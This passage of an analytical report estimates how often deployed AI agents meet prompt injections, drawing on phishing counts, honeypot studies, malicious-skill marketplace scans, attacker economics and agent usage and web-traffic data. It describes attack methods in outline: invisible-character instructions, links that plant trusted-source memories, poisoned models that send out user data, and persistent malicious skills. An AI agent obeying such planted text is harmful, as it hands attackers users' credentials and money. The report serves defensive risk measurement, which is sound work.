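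Counts of this kind can also be badly wrong if they measure use of a technique rather than intent to attack an AI. In "ASCII smuggling", an attacker writes instructions in invisible characters that a model can read but a person cannot. Microsoft's detection rule for this technique matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). The article reports that phishers were using the technique, so someone who saw only the daily totals could mistake the increase for a sixtyfold surge in attacks on AI.

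The messages turned out to be ordinary phishing. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that the senders used invisible characters to break up words so that email filters would not recognise them, not to attack an AI assistant. Specificity collapsed overnight because attackers changed their behaviour, so error rates measured in one month may not hold in the next.

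*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. If a filter quarantines such an email as ordinary phishing, counts of prompt injections may omit it.

Comparable figures for Gmail, shared documents and calendar invitations do not seem to be public. A related channel is links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Check Point Research recounts that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links whose prompts also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were promoting themselves, but they had no authority over what a user's assistant remembers, so the links count as attacks under the definitions used here. Nobody has reported how many people clicked on them.

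### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. They ran two decoys in a commercial cloud and two at a university from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The four recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 interactions per decoy per day.

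Nearly 80% of the interactions were only requests for information, such as which models or software version the server had. Most prompts were trivial, such as a request to multiply 7 by 8, and were probably sent to check that a model would answer. But attackers also tried to read password files, steal cloud credentials and run cryptocurrency-mining code.

These attacks target a machine that runs a model, and they don't require an agent to obey text it reads while working for someone else. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but their decoys read no web pages or email, so there was little opportunity for any. The closest they saw were attempts to create altered models on the server. One attempt added an instruction to send user data to an outside address, which could have affected any agent that relied on that model. The address was a placeholder, so this was probably a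 test.

For the same reason, analysts should not use other counts of probing as attack rates for agents. According to Check Point, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded roughly 91,000 sessions of attackers probing language model deployments in one quarter. That number also depends on how many sensors GreyNoise operates.

The interaction rate at a decoy depends on where it is and how it responds. One of the cloud decoys received 156,169 interactions, while one of the university decoys received 20,465. The two decoys that gave fixed answers drew more than twice as many interactions as the two that adapted their answers, but from about the same number of addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total. The number of addresses is therefore probably a better guide to the number of attackers than the number of interactions, though one attacker can use many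 addresses.

Other decoys are meant to catch attacks by AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid prompt injections in a server that looked easy to break into. An AI agent might follow the injected instructions, which an ordinary attack program would ignore. To separate agents from people, they also measured reply times, since their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and identified 8 possible AI agents, at least one of which replied so slowly that it was probably a person.

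One in a million is the share of all attackers that were detected as AI, so it doesn't directly measure how often agents are attacked. It may also understate the share of attackers that are AI, because an agent that ignores the planted text isn't counted. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such injections. If so, this kind of decoy detects a smaller share of AI attackers over time, and its count could fall even as the number of AI attackers grows.

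Whether a decoy sees more or fewer attacks than an ordinary system depends on who is attacking. Reworr and Volkov gave their decoys names that suggested government defence sites and had them listed in search engines that hackers use, which presumably attracted extra attacks. Elzer and colleagues did not advertise theirs, and automated scanners try addresses fairly indiscriminately, so their result is probably a reasonable guide to what an equally exposed Ollama server receives. But an agent that sorts email usually has no open port for a scanner to find.

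Skilled attackers may avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% when it didn't. A decoy can therefore record too much crude scanning and too few careful attacks.

Researchers could measure how often agents are attacked by setting up mailboxes or code repositories that appear to have an agent reading them, and counting the prompt injections that arrive. They would need to vary how visible the agent is, because people who don't know an inbox has an AI assistant have less reason to attack it.

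### Malicious skills

Add-on marketplaces are easier to measure because researchers can download nearly everything on offer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public code. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each in isolation for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two reviewers then confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

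Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. The same rate across all the rejected candidates would add about 80 skills and raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained dormant code that did not run within the 60 seconds. If all that code were malicious, the share would be about 4%. This seems unlikely, because most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but failed the final review were legitimate, such as tools for testing security. None of these figures includes malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no suspicious pattern.

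*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined three marketplaces and found 82 skills that hid an attack behind a useful function. People reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills, so 82 is a minimum. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills planted on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share of listings |
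|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub only | More than 800 | About 20% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 300, probably in large part because a few attackers upload skills in bulk. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and without that actor the share would be 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that the 703 malicious skills it analysed from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns. A scan's result may therefore depend mostly on whether such a campaign was under way in the marketplace at the time.

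The totals also depend on how researchers count. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, far fewer than other counts for the same marketplace, partly because the reviewers didn't have time to check everything their detectors had flagged. They counted all versions of a skill as one but counted it again if it reappeared under a new name or author, so an attacker who uploaded the same skill under 50 names would add 50 to the total.

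Estimating compromises from malicious skills also requires a separate success rate. Liu and colleagues found that 110 of the 157 malicious skills download and run outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 try to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and 8 do both. When a skill contains a script that steals passwords, the theft may succeed as soon as the agent runs the script, whether or not the model would resist a planted instruction. Multiplying the number of such skills by a 0.5% success rate from a prompt injection test would therefore probably greatly understate the number of compromises.

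### Weak add-ons and tool servers

Far more add-ons have a weakness than have a malicious author. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, about 160 times the share they confirmed as malicious. Check Point found that 43% of the 221 OpenClaw skills it examined had patterns that could let an attacker inject commands. A developer can introduce such a pattern by accident, and it causes no encounter with an attack until someone exploits it.

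Most figures for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are of this kind. Check Point found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests live servers on the internet for ten categories of vulnerability. These studies help estimate how many servers an attacker could take over, but not how many were built to attack their users.

The number of servers is better documented. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from several registries in mid-2025. Check Point also describes GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 code repositories. Dividing 150 by 67,057 would not give a meaningful share, because the repositories and the registry listings come from different populations and dates.

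### Listings and installations

An agent encounters a malicious skill only if someone installs it, so the share of listings can differ greatly from the share of installations. Let $m$ be the malicious share of listings, and let $r$ be the average number of installations of a malicious skill divided by the average for other skills. Then

$$\text{malicious share of installations} = \frac{m \times r}{m \times r + (1 - m)}$$

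If 0.16% of listings are malicious and each gets a tenth as many installations as an ordinary skill, 0.016% of installations are malicious. If attackers use familiar brand names or fake popularity to get ten times as many installations as an ordinary skill, the share is 1.6%.

Check Point reports that one campaign, ClawHavoc, placed 44 malicious skills in the OpenClaw store and that they were downloaded more than 12,500 times, an average of about 280 per skill. According to Check Point, each download installed a program that steals credentials. But download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, such as those by researchers who scan marketplaces, so the number of affected deployments could be much lower. To calculate $r$, we would also need the average number of downloads for legitimate skills in the same store.

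A malicious skill can also keep affecting agents after its listing is removed. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but that doesn't necessarily remove the copies people have installed. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, once activated, makes every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. A scan could therefore find no malicious skills in a marketplace while agents that installed one months earlier are still compromised.

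## How attackers choose targets

Counts from crawls, logs and marketplaces record what attackers did given how easy and how worthwhile it was to hijack agents at the time. If either changes, attackers will probably plant more instructions or fewer. An analyst therefore can't measure attack density once and multiply the same figure by every success rate.

### When an attack pays

The economic argument about cybercrime explains why attackers leave alone many systems that they could break into. Most attackers want money, and an attack makes money on average only if the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of trying. Even then, other crimes may pay better.

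Florêncio and Herley (2011) used this argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* to explain why most internet users escape harm. In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

Their explanation is that most criminals attack a large population with one method, and pay for the failures as well as the successes. The method is worth using only if

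$$(1 - b)\sum_{i} p_i \times G_i > C$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is what the attacker gains from that person, $b$ is the probability that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway, and $C$ is the cost of the whole campaign.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Florêncio and Herley calculate that the attack would then open about one account for every million people attacked. If 100 criminals tried it, they would all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Someone with this password would be easy to rob, but is fairly safe because too few other people make the same mistake for the attack to be profitable.

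The same calculation works for agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal spends $1,000 a month on emails with planted instructions, and agents read 10,000 of them. Each successful theft brings in $200, but banks and other services stop 95% of attempts. If agents obey 2% of the emails, 10 of the 200 attempted thefts go through and the criminal takes in $2,000. If they obey 0.5%, the criminal takes in $500 and loses money. The break-even success rate is 1%. But if the criminal could make a $1,500 profit from ordinary phishing with the same effort, attacking agents is the better choice only if the success rate is above 2.5%.

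Florêncio and Herley give a real example of a better alternative for attackers. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European payment card without knowing its PIN, but thieves had little reason to bother, because shops in Europe also accepted American cards, which had no PIN.

Turning access into money can be harder than getting access. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money by a reversible transfer and forward it by an irreversible one. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A criminal who gets a bank password from a hijacked agent still needs a mule.

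When an attack takes work on each target, the attacker must also find the targets worth that work. Herley shows that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Attackers probably find it hard to tell from outside whether a company's email agent can pay invoices without approval, unless the company advertises this ability.

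### Objections to the argument

Most of the people whose planted instructions Google found on the public web seemed to be joking or experimenting, not trying to make money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame. They also exclude advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for states, that pursue a chosen target for a long time. A prankster who adds a hidden line to a personal website spends almost nothing and may leave it there even if no agent ever follows it. An intelligence agency might spend far more to get into one official's inbox than any thief could make from it.

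Estimating density separately for each motive is better than counting amusement or secrets as part of $G$, because only attacks for profit should depend strongly on the success rate. Amusement and secrets are also hard to price, and without a price the inequality predicts very little.

Automation also lowers the cost of attacking. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose a program has 500 users and an attacker can make $10 from each, or $5,000 in total. The attacker would lose money if the exploit cost $20,000 to develop, but would make a profit if an AI system could develop it for $1,000. Programs that had too few users to be worth attacking could therefore become targets.

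Criminals can already buy tools for attacking agents on criminal forums, from about $150 a month, according to *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. An invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant might read it without the user doing anything.

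The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not how many people have bought the tools or whether any buyer has made money. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one sample PDF, because of its position in the file. It also speculates that criminals are "not sufficiently incentivized" to change their methods on a large scale while attacks on people still work so well. If so, the success of attacks on people is limiting attacks on agents, and better protection for people could push criminals towards agents.

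Cheap tools reduce only some of an attacker's costs. A program that writes malicious invitations doesn't help an attacker recruit money mules, and $150 was never a serious obstacle to a criminal who expected to steal thousands.

The reach of planted text may matter more than its price. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with mass email or a web page that many agents visit. If the emails in the earlier example reached 100,000 agents for the same $1,000, the break-even success rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Agents that seem resistant in tests could then be worth attacking. But scalable attacks are hard to hide, and Herley notes that they attract defenders and rival criminals. Once a mail filter recognises the message, the campaign may stop working.

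More capable agents are also worth more to an attacker, because a hijacked agent is more likely to complete a fraudulent purchase without getting stuck. According to Google, past AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. Doubling the value of a theft in the example would halve the break-even success rate to 0.5%. But newer models have often been harder to hijack too, so $G$ may rise while $p$ falls, and profit could rise or fall.

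Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. This forecast is reasonable and fits the rise in malicious injections between Google's scans. But neither Google nor Proofpoint documents a criminal who makes a living from hijacked agents. Such a case would probably change other criminals' behaviour more than another published attack success rate would.

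### How density responds to success rates

The formula $N \times d \times s$ still works if $d$ and $s$ describe the same period, because a measured density already reflects what attackers chose to do. The error comes from changing $s$ but not $d$, for example by combining a 2025 density with the success rate of a model released in 2027.

Suppose safeguards improve everywhere, and the success rate of attacks meant to steal money falls from 2% to 0.5%. With a fixed density of attacks, compromises from these attacks would fall by a factor of 4. If three quarters of the thieves also gave up, these compromises would fall by a factor of 16. Pranks might continue at the same density, in which case compromises from pranks would fall only as much as their success rate did.

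Attackers also increase their attacks on agents that prove easy to hijack. If a popular new agent turns out to be one of these, the first estimate of compromises will probably be too low, because it will use an attack density from before attackers noticed.

Attackers who publish to everyone respond to the average agent rather than to any one deployment. If a single company improves its safeguards, its own $s$ falls, but it still encounters about as many malicious web pages. If most companies improve theirs, attacks become less profitable and even the companies that did nothing benefit, which Florêncio and Herley describe as a free-rider effect. A weak agent may therefore go a year without trouble mainly because other companies' agents are well defended.

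### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Software security has much better data on how exploitability relates to exploitation. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). This equals 1.4% of the number of flaws added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The drop doesn't show that attackers did less, since the ratio also falls when researchers publish more flaws. The 1.4% also isn't the share of the newly listed flaws that were exploited, because attackers may first exploit a flaw long after its publication.

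The result is similar for flaws published in 2025. CyberScoop reports that attackers had exploited 422 of more than 40,000, or about 1%, by the end of that year. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 10,000 flaws from 2025 with exploit code. Even if all 422 were among them, attackers exploited only about 4% of them. Much of the AI-generated exploit code did not work, so some of the remaining flaws were less exploitable than they looked.

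So far, making flaws easier to find has not made them more likely to be exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance. This is only weak evidence about attackers who use AI themselves, since many of the published flaws presumably came from researchers who wanted them fixed.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to identify the few flaws that attackers will use. Every day, it estimates the probability that someone will observe each flaw on the CVE list being exploited within the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that the scores come from a machine learning model with several thousand inputs. A few security companies supply the training data, using sensors on their customers' networks that record exploitation attempts.

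EPSS is designed to leave out whether attackers have exploited a flaw before, so its scores are too low for flaws they have already exploited. Mell and Spring's white paper, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a second metric that uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. Suppose a flaw scored 5% in each of twelve successive 30-day periods. If the periods were independent, the probability of exploitation in at least one of them would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

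Adding these probabilities across many flaws gives the expected number that attackers have exploited. You can compare this with the length of a list of known cases. If 1,000 flaws had an average probability of 8%, a complete list should contain about 80 of them. Mell and Spring treat such totals as lower bounds because the underlying scores are too low for some flaws. They also say the metric's margin of error is unknown, since testing it would require exploitation data that companies don't publish.

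### What an equivalent for agents would need

A similar system for agents would need a catalogue of attack techniques, with the date each became public. It would also need sensors on a large and varied set of deployments to record which techniques attackers try. The records would have to include techniques that nobody tried, because the popular ones alone cannot show what makes attackers choose a technique. The system's inputs for each technique could include its success rate against current agents, the permissions it requires, whether a working example is public, and how an attacker would make money from it. One could then measure how much the success rate helps to predict use.

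Even a good system of this kind would not provide $d$. EPSS predicts whether anyone will be seen exploiting a flaw, and a score of 90% is compatible with either one attempt or ten million in the next month. To estimate density, the sensors would have to count both the attacks and the harmless items that agents read.

The analogy is also weak because prompt injections are harder to count than software flaws. A software flaw usually affects particular versions of a program, and a patch can remove it. Prompt injection exploits a weakness that agents share, and an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. It is unclear when two such requests should count as one technique, so agents have no obvious equivalent to the count of flaws behind a figure like 1.4%. The figure also shouldn't be read as the share of vulnerable deployments that attackers would target, because it is a share of flaws,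 and a single exploited flaw can affect one computer or millions.

Planted instructions are also harder to detect than software exploits. An attempt to exploit a known software flaw often has a recognisable form, while a planted instruction may look like an ordinary business request. If the sensors missed the subtler attacks, a model trained on their data would learn to predict which attacks are easy to detect.

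### Expert estimates of attempt rates

Where no counts exist, analysts can combine several rough arguments or ask experts. Murray and colleagues did both in their study of criminals who use AI to attack other people's systems. In one of their scenarios, a group of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. To estimate how much AI would help, they first needed to know how many attacks such a group attempts each year without it. They found little data on failed attacks, so they estimated the number in three ways.

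| Basis | Reasoning | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Working capacity | An average attempt takes about five person-days. Six people could make six attempts a week, reduced to three because teams don't work with perfect efficiency. | 150 |
| Past attacks | Each person succeeds three or four times a year, and about 10% of attempts succeed. | 350 |
| Motivation | The group wants about one ransom a month, 10% of attempts succeed, and 30% of those lead to payment. | 400 |

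Murray and colleagues gave more weight to capacity and chose 200 as the most likely value, with a 5th percentile of 75 and a 95th percentile of 500. They were even less certain how many such groups there are, and chose 10 as the most likely value, with a range from 1 to 40.

The three results agree to within a factor of three, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates of 350 and 400 both assume that 10% of attempts succeed. They would fall to 175 and 200 if 20% succeeded, and rise to 700 and 800 if 5% did. The estimate from past attacks also relies largely on counts per affiliate (a customer who uses a larger gang's ransomware), and an affiliate can be one person or a whole group. If three or four successes a year were typical of a ten-person group, the result would be about 35 attempts, not 350.

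Motivation also complicates the link between how often attacks succeed and how often they are attempted. A group that needs one ransom a month has to attack more often when fewer attacks succeed, so better defences could increase the number of attempts until the group reaches its capacity or finds other work. By the profit argument, better defences would reduce attempts. Both arguments may be right over different periods.

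None of these numbers should go into an estimate of attacks on agents, because a ransomware attempt takes days of skilled work, whereas someone can plant an instruction on a web page in minutes. Only the method can be reused. For instructions planted in emails, an analyst could compare the number of messages that users of criminal tools can send, the number that mail filters catch (corrected for those they miss), and the number that criminals would have to send to cover their costs. The comparison is most useful if the estimates rest on different assumptions, and here only the last one requires an attack success rate.

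Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the effect of AI in two rounds. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This procedure reveals disagreements that a single average would hide, and lets people correct misunderstandings.

It does not ensure the experts know how uncertain they should be. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between each expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range. They found values from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their ranges much less than others when they disagreed with the group. The whole group could also be wrong. Experts on attacks against agents would have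 fewer past cases to learn from than experts on ransomware, so their ranges should probably be wider.

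## Exposure: how often agents take in content an attacker can reach

The number of attacks an agent encounters is the attack density multiplied by exposure, which is the number of items the agent processes through channels an attacker can reach. Both numbers must count the same kind of item, so if a scan measured injections per web page, exposure has to be measured in web pages. Companies publish many figures about how much people use agents, but very few of those figures count items.

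### Users, agents and permissions

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*, which relays a figure from OpenAI's chief executive. But much of what they do involves no outside content. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many turns call external tools in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. A turn is one request and everything the system does in response. In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one external tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. Some of those calls only ran code or edited the user's own files. Users also paste in or upload documents that strangers wrote, which needs no tool call.

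Agent use also varies widely between users. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens of all individual users. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as many tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. An estimate that gives every user the same exposure would assign most of it to people who hardly use agents. Output tokens are a poor measure of exposure, though, because an agent can read fifty web pages and write only one paragraph.

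Counting agents has a similar problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, notes that configuration files show an agent is installed even when it isn't running. How long agents run also varies widely between users. The median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because they ran several agents at once. OpenAI's staff are unusual, and about two thirds of outside users never ran two Codex turns at the same time during the week Johnston and colleagues studied.

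Permissions describe what an agent may read or do, not how often it reads content an attacker can reach. An agent that may read a mailbox has no exposure through email until it opens a message, and an agent with almost no permissions can still read thousands of strangers' web pages.

### Candidate measures

Several kinds of record could stand in for exposure:

| Measure | What an attacker can reach | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
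|---|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | Any page the attacker publishes or can post on | Agent developers, content-delivery networks | Networks miss agents that don't identify themselves |
| Emails read | Any inbox whose address the attacker knows | Email providers, assistant developers | An agent may read only some delivered messages |
| Repositories opened | Code, issues and comments open to outsiders | Code hosts, coding agent developers | A repository may hold one outside contribution or thousands |
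| Tool calls | Depends on the tool | Model providers, operators | Many calls return nothing a stranger wrote, while one call can return fifty emails |
| Add-ons installed | Whatever the add-on's author controls | Registries | An agent may use an add-on daily or never |
| Hours of unattended work | Nothing directly | Agent developers | An hour may involve no outside items or thousands |

Counts of pages or emails can be used directly in the formula, but counts of tool calls or hours must first be multiplied by a conversion rate. An agent that makes 300 tool calls a day reads about 11,000 web pages a year if a tenth of those calls each fetch one page, and about 55,000 if half do. Companies that run agents could calculate this rate from their logs, but outsiders mostly have to guess.

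### Usage data from developers and registries

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wide range of agents. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, and used Claude to classify them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This suggests that code repositories are one of the main channels to measure.

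Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make many calls are overrepresented compared with a sample of deployments. This is partly an advantage for estimating exposure, since busy agents presumably read more. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so the sample doesn't show how many calls a typical deployment makes. It also doesn't show how many calls returned text from strangers, because the classification covers only the field, risk and autonomy of each call. Some of the calls were probably security tests rather than real use.

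Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Total exposure depends on the mean, so a stable median could hide an increase among the heaviest users. In a later study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

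A user's exposure can also grow without the user making more requests. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two Perplexity products on nearly identical first queries. The Computer agent worked for 26 minutes per session without the user, while the simpler Search worked for 33 seconds. If the number of pages read rose in proportion to time, switching from Search to Computer would multiply exposure by 47. The true increase is probably smaller, because an agent spends some of that time on analysis and writing.

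User requests give a rough idea of which channels matter. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analyzed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser and its assistant. Personal use made up 55% of queries to the agent, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. Two subtopics, courses and shopping for goods, together accounted for 22%. A shopping agent is likely to read product listings and reviews, which outsiders can write, while an agent that helps with a course may spend its time on a platform that requires a login. But an agent may read one page or fifty for a single query, so shares of queries aren't shares of exposure. Comet's early users also came disproportionately from wealthier countries and from digital and knowledge-intensive work.

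Registries provide data across many developers' products. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol servers and found download data for 3,854 of them. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein warns that a download records an installation, not a tool call. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine every day could download the same server thirty times a month, while an agent that installed it once and uses it constantly would add nothing to later months' counts. The count also excludes remote servers and connectors that come preinstalled in chatbots.

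Stein also found that "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The calculation treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with nine tools that change files and one that searches the web counts as 90% action, even if the agent only uses it to search. The trend is therefore better evidence of what newly installed tools allow agents to do than of how much outside content agents read.

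### Page fetches seen by content-delivery networks

Content-delivery networks such as Cloudflare pass web pages from sites to their visitors, so they can count requests from many companies' agents. Cloudflare sorts AI bots by purpose, and its "user action" category covers visits a bot makes because a user asked a chatbot something. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) reports that these requests grew more than 15-fold in 2025, but elsewhere it puts the increase at over 21-fold. Crawling to train models was still far more common, at up to 32 times the volume of user action.

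User action made up 3.66% of AI bot requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.82% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026*, which compiles Cloudflare's data. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* specifies that this is a share of requests from verified AI crawlers. Another 38.86% came from bots with mixed purposes. If all of those requests had been for users, the share would have been 42.5%, almost 12 times as high. The data don't show how many were, but the true share is probably much closer to 3.66%, because the mixed category includes Google's main crawler, which gathers pages for search and training.

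Traffic labels can be even more misleading. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts all non-human traffic as "agent traffic" when it says that agent traffic passed half of all internet traffic in 2026. In 2025, AI bots other than Google's crawler made only 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, and most of those requests were for training.

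Agents also can't read every page they request, because sites refuse some requests. Elbeyoglu (2026) found in *AI Bot Traffic by Country* that sites refused 17% of AI bot requests on Cloudflare's network in October 2026, up from 10% in July. If sites refused requests made for users at the same rate, the number of requests would overstate the number of pages read by about a fifth. The rate for those requests could be quite different, since sites refused only 3.7% of requests from Google's crawler.

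Other errors make the count too low. Some agents don't identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers from Perplexity and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not declare itself as an agent. Traffic from an agent that works inside a person's browser may look like that person's own. Such agents are among the most likely to be logged in to the user's accounts, so missing one matters more than missing a typical agent. An agent may also read a copy of a page that a search crawler saved earlier. The network would then record only the crawler's visit, however many agents read the copy.

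Most fetches for users also come from one product. Cloudflare attributed nearly three quarters of user action requests in July 2025 to ChatGPT's fetcher, so trends in the category may be a poor guide to smaller agents. Total AI traffic is also an unreliable measure of agent activity. Akamai, another content-delivery network, saw AI bot requests grow in December 2025 while agent activity fell in nearly every industry after the Cyber Week sales. An estimate based on a few weeks of shopping data could therefore be well off for the year.

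An analyst can use these growth rates and shares to update an older estimate of exposure. To make an estimate in the first place, the analyst needs the number of pages fetched and the number of agents that fetched them, ideally broken down by product and type of site.

### Weighting by visits

Exposure also determines which attack density to use. A crawl measures the density among crawled pages, but an agent's encounters depend on the density among the pages it visits. If $v_k$ is the share of an agent's page visits that go to sites in group $k$, and $d_k$ is the density in that group, then

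$$d_{\text{visited}} = \sum_{k} v_k \times d_k$$

The two densities differ because injections are less common on the most popular sites. Suppose there are two groups of sites, with invented numbers chosen to reproduce the density of 8.1 injected pages per million in the October 2025 crawl:

| Sites | Injected pages per million | Share of crawled pages | Share of the agent's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
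| Popular | 0.5 | 20% | 90% |
| Other | 10 | 80% | 10% |

The density of injected pages is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.1 per million among crawled pages. Among visited pages it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 per million, less than a fifth as high. At the visited-page density, an agent that reads 20,000 pages a year would encounter an injected page about once every 34 years, compared with once every 6 years at the crawled-page density.

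Search can undo much of this difference. If the agent mostly researches obscure questions and 60% of its visits go to less popular sites, the density rises to 6.2 per million. Attackers can also push their pages up the search results, as in the cryptocurrency campaigns that Zscaler found. In the example, sending just one visit in 150,000 to a promoted malicious page would bring the density back to 8.1 per million. If one visit in 10,000 went to such a page, the density would be about 101 per million, and nearly all encounters would involve promoted pages.

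A few pages could therefore determine the result, which makes a visit-weighted density harder to measure than a crawl density. Researchers could measure it by sampling pages in proportion to how often agents fetch them and checking those pages for injections.

Without fetch logs, analysts can use published rankings of site popularity, but these mostly reflect visits by people. Injection rates also vary by type of site. They are elevated on job listing and shopping sites, but Khodayari and colleagues found relatively low rates on banking and air travel sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Human Security, in which more than 95% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 involved retail, media or travel. If agents' visits follow the same pattern, the low rate on travel sites would partly offset the high rate on shopping sites. But agents made up only a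 tiny part of that traffic, so their pattern could be different.

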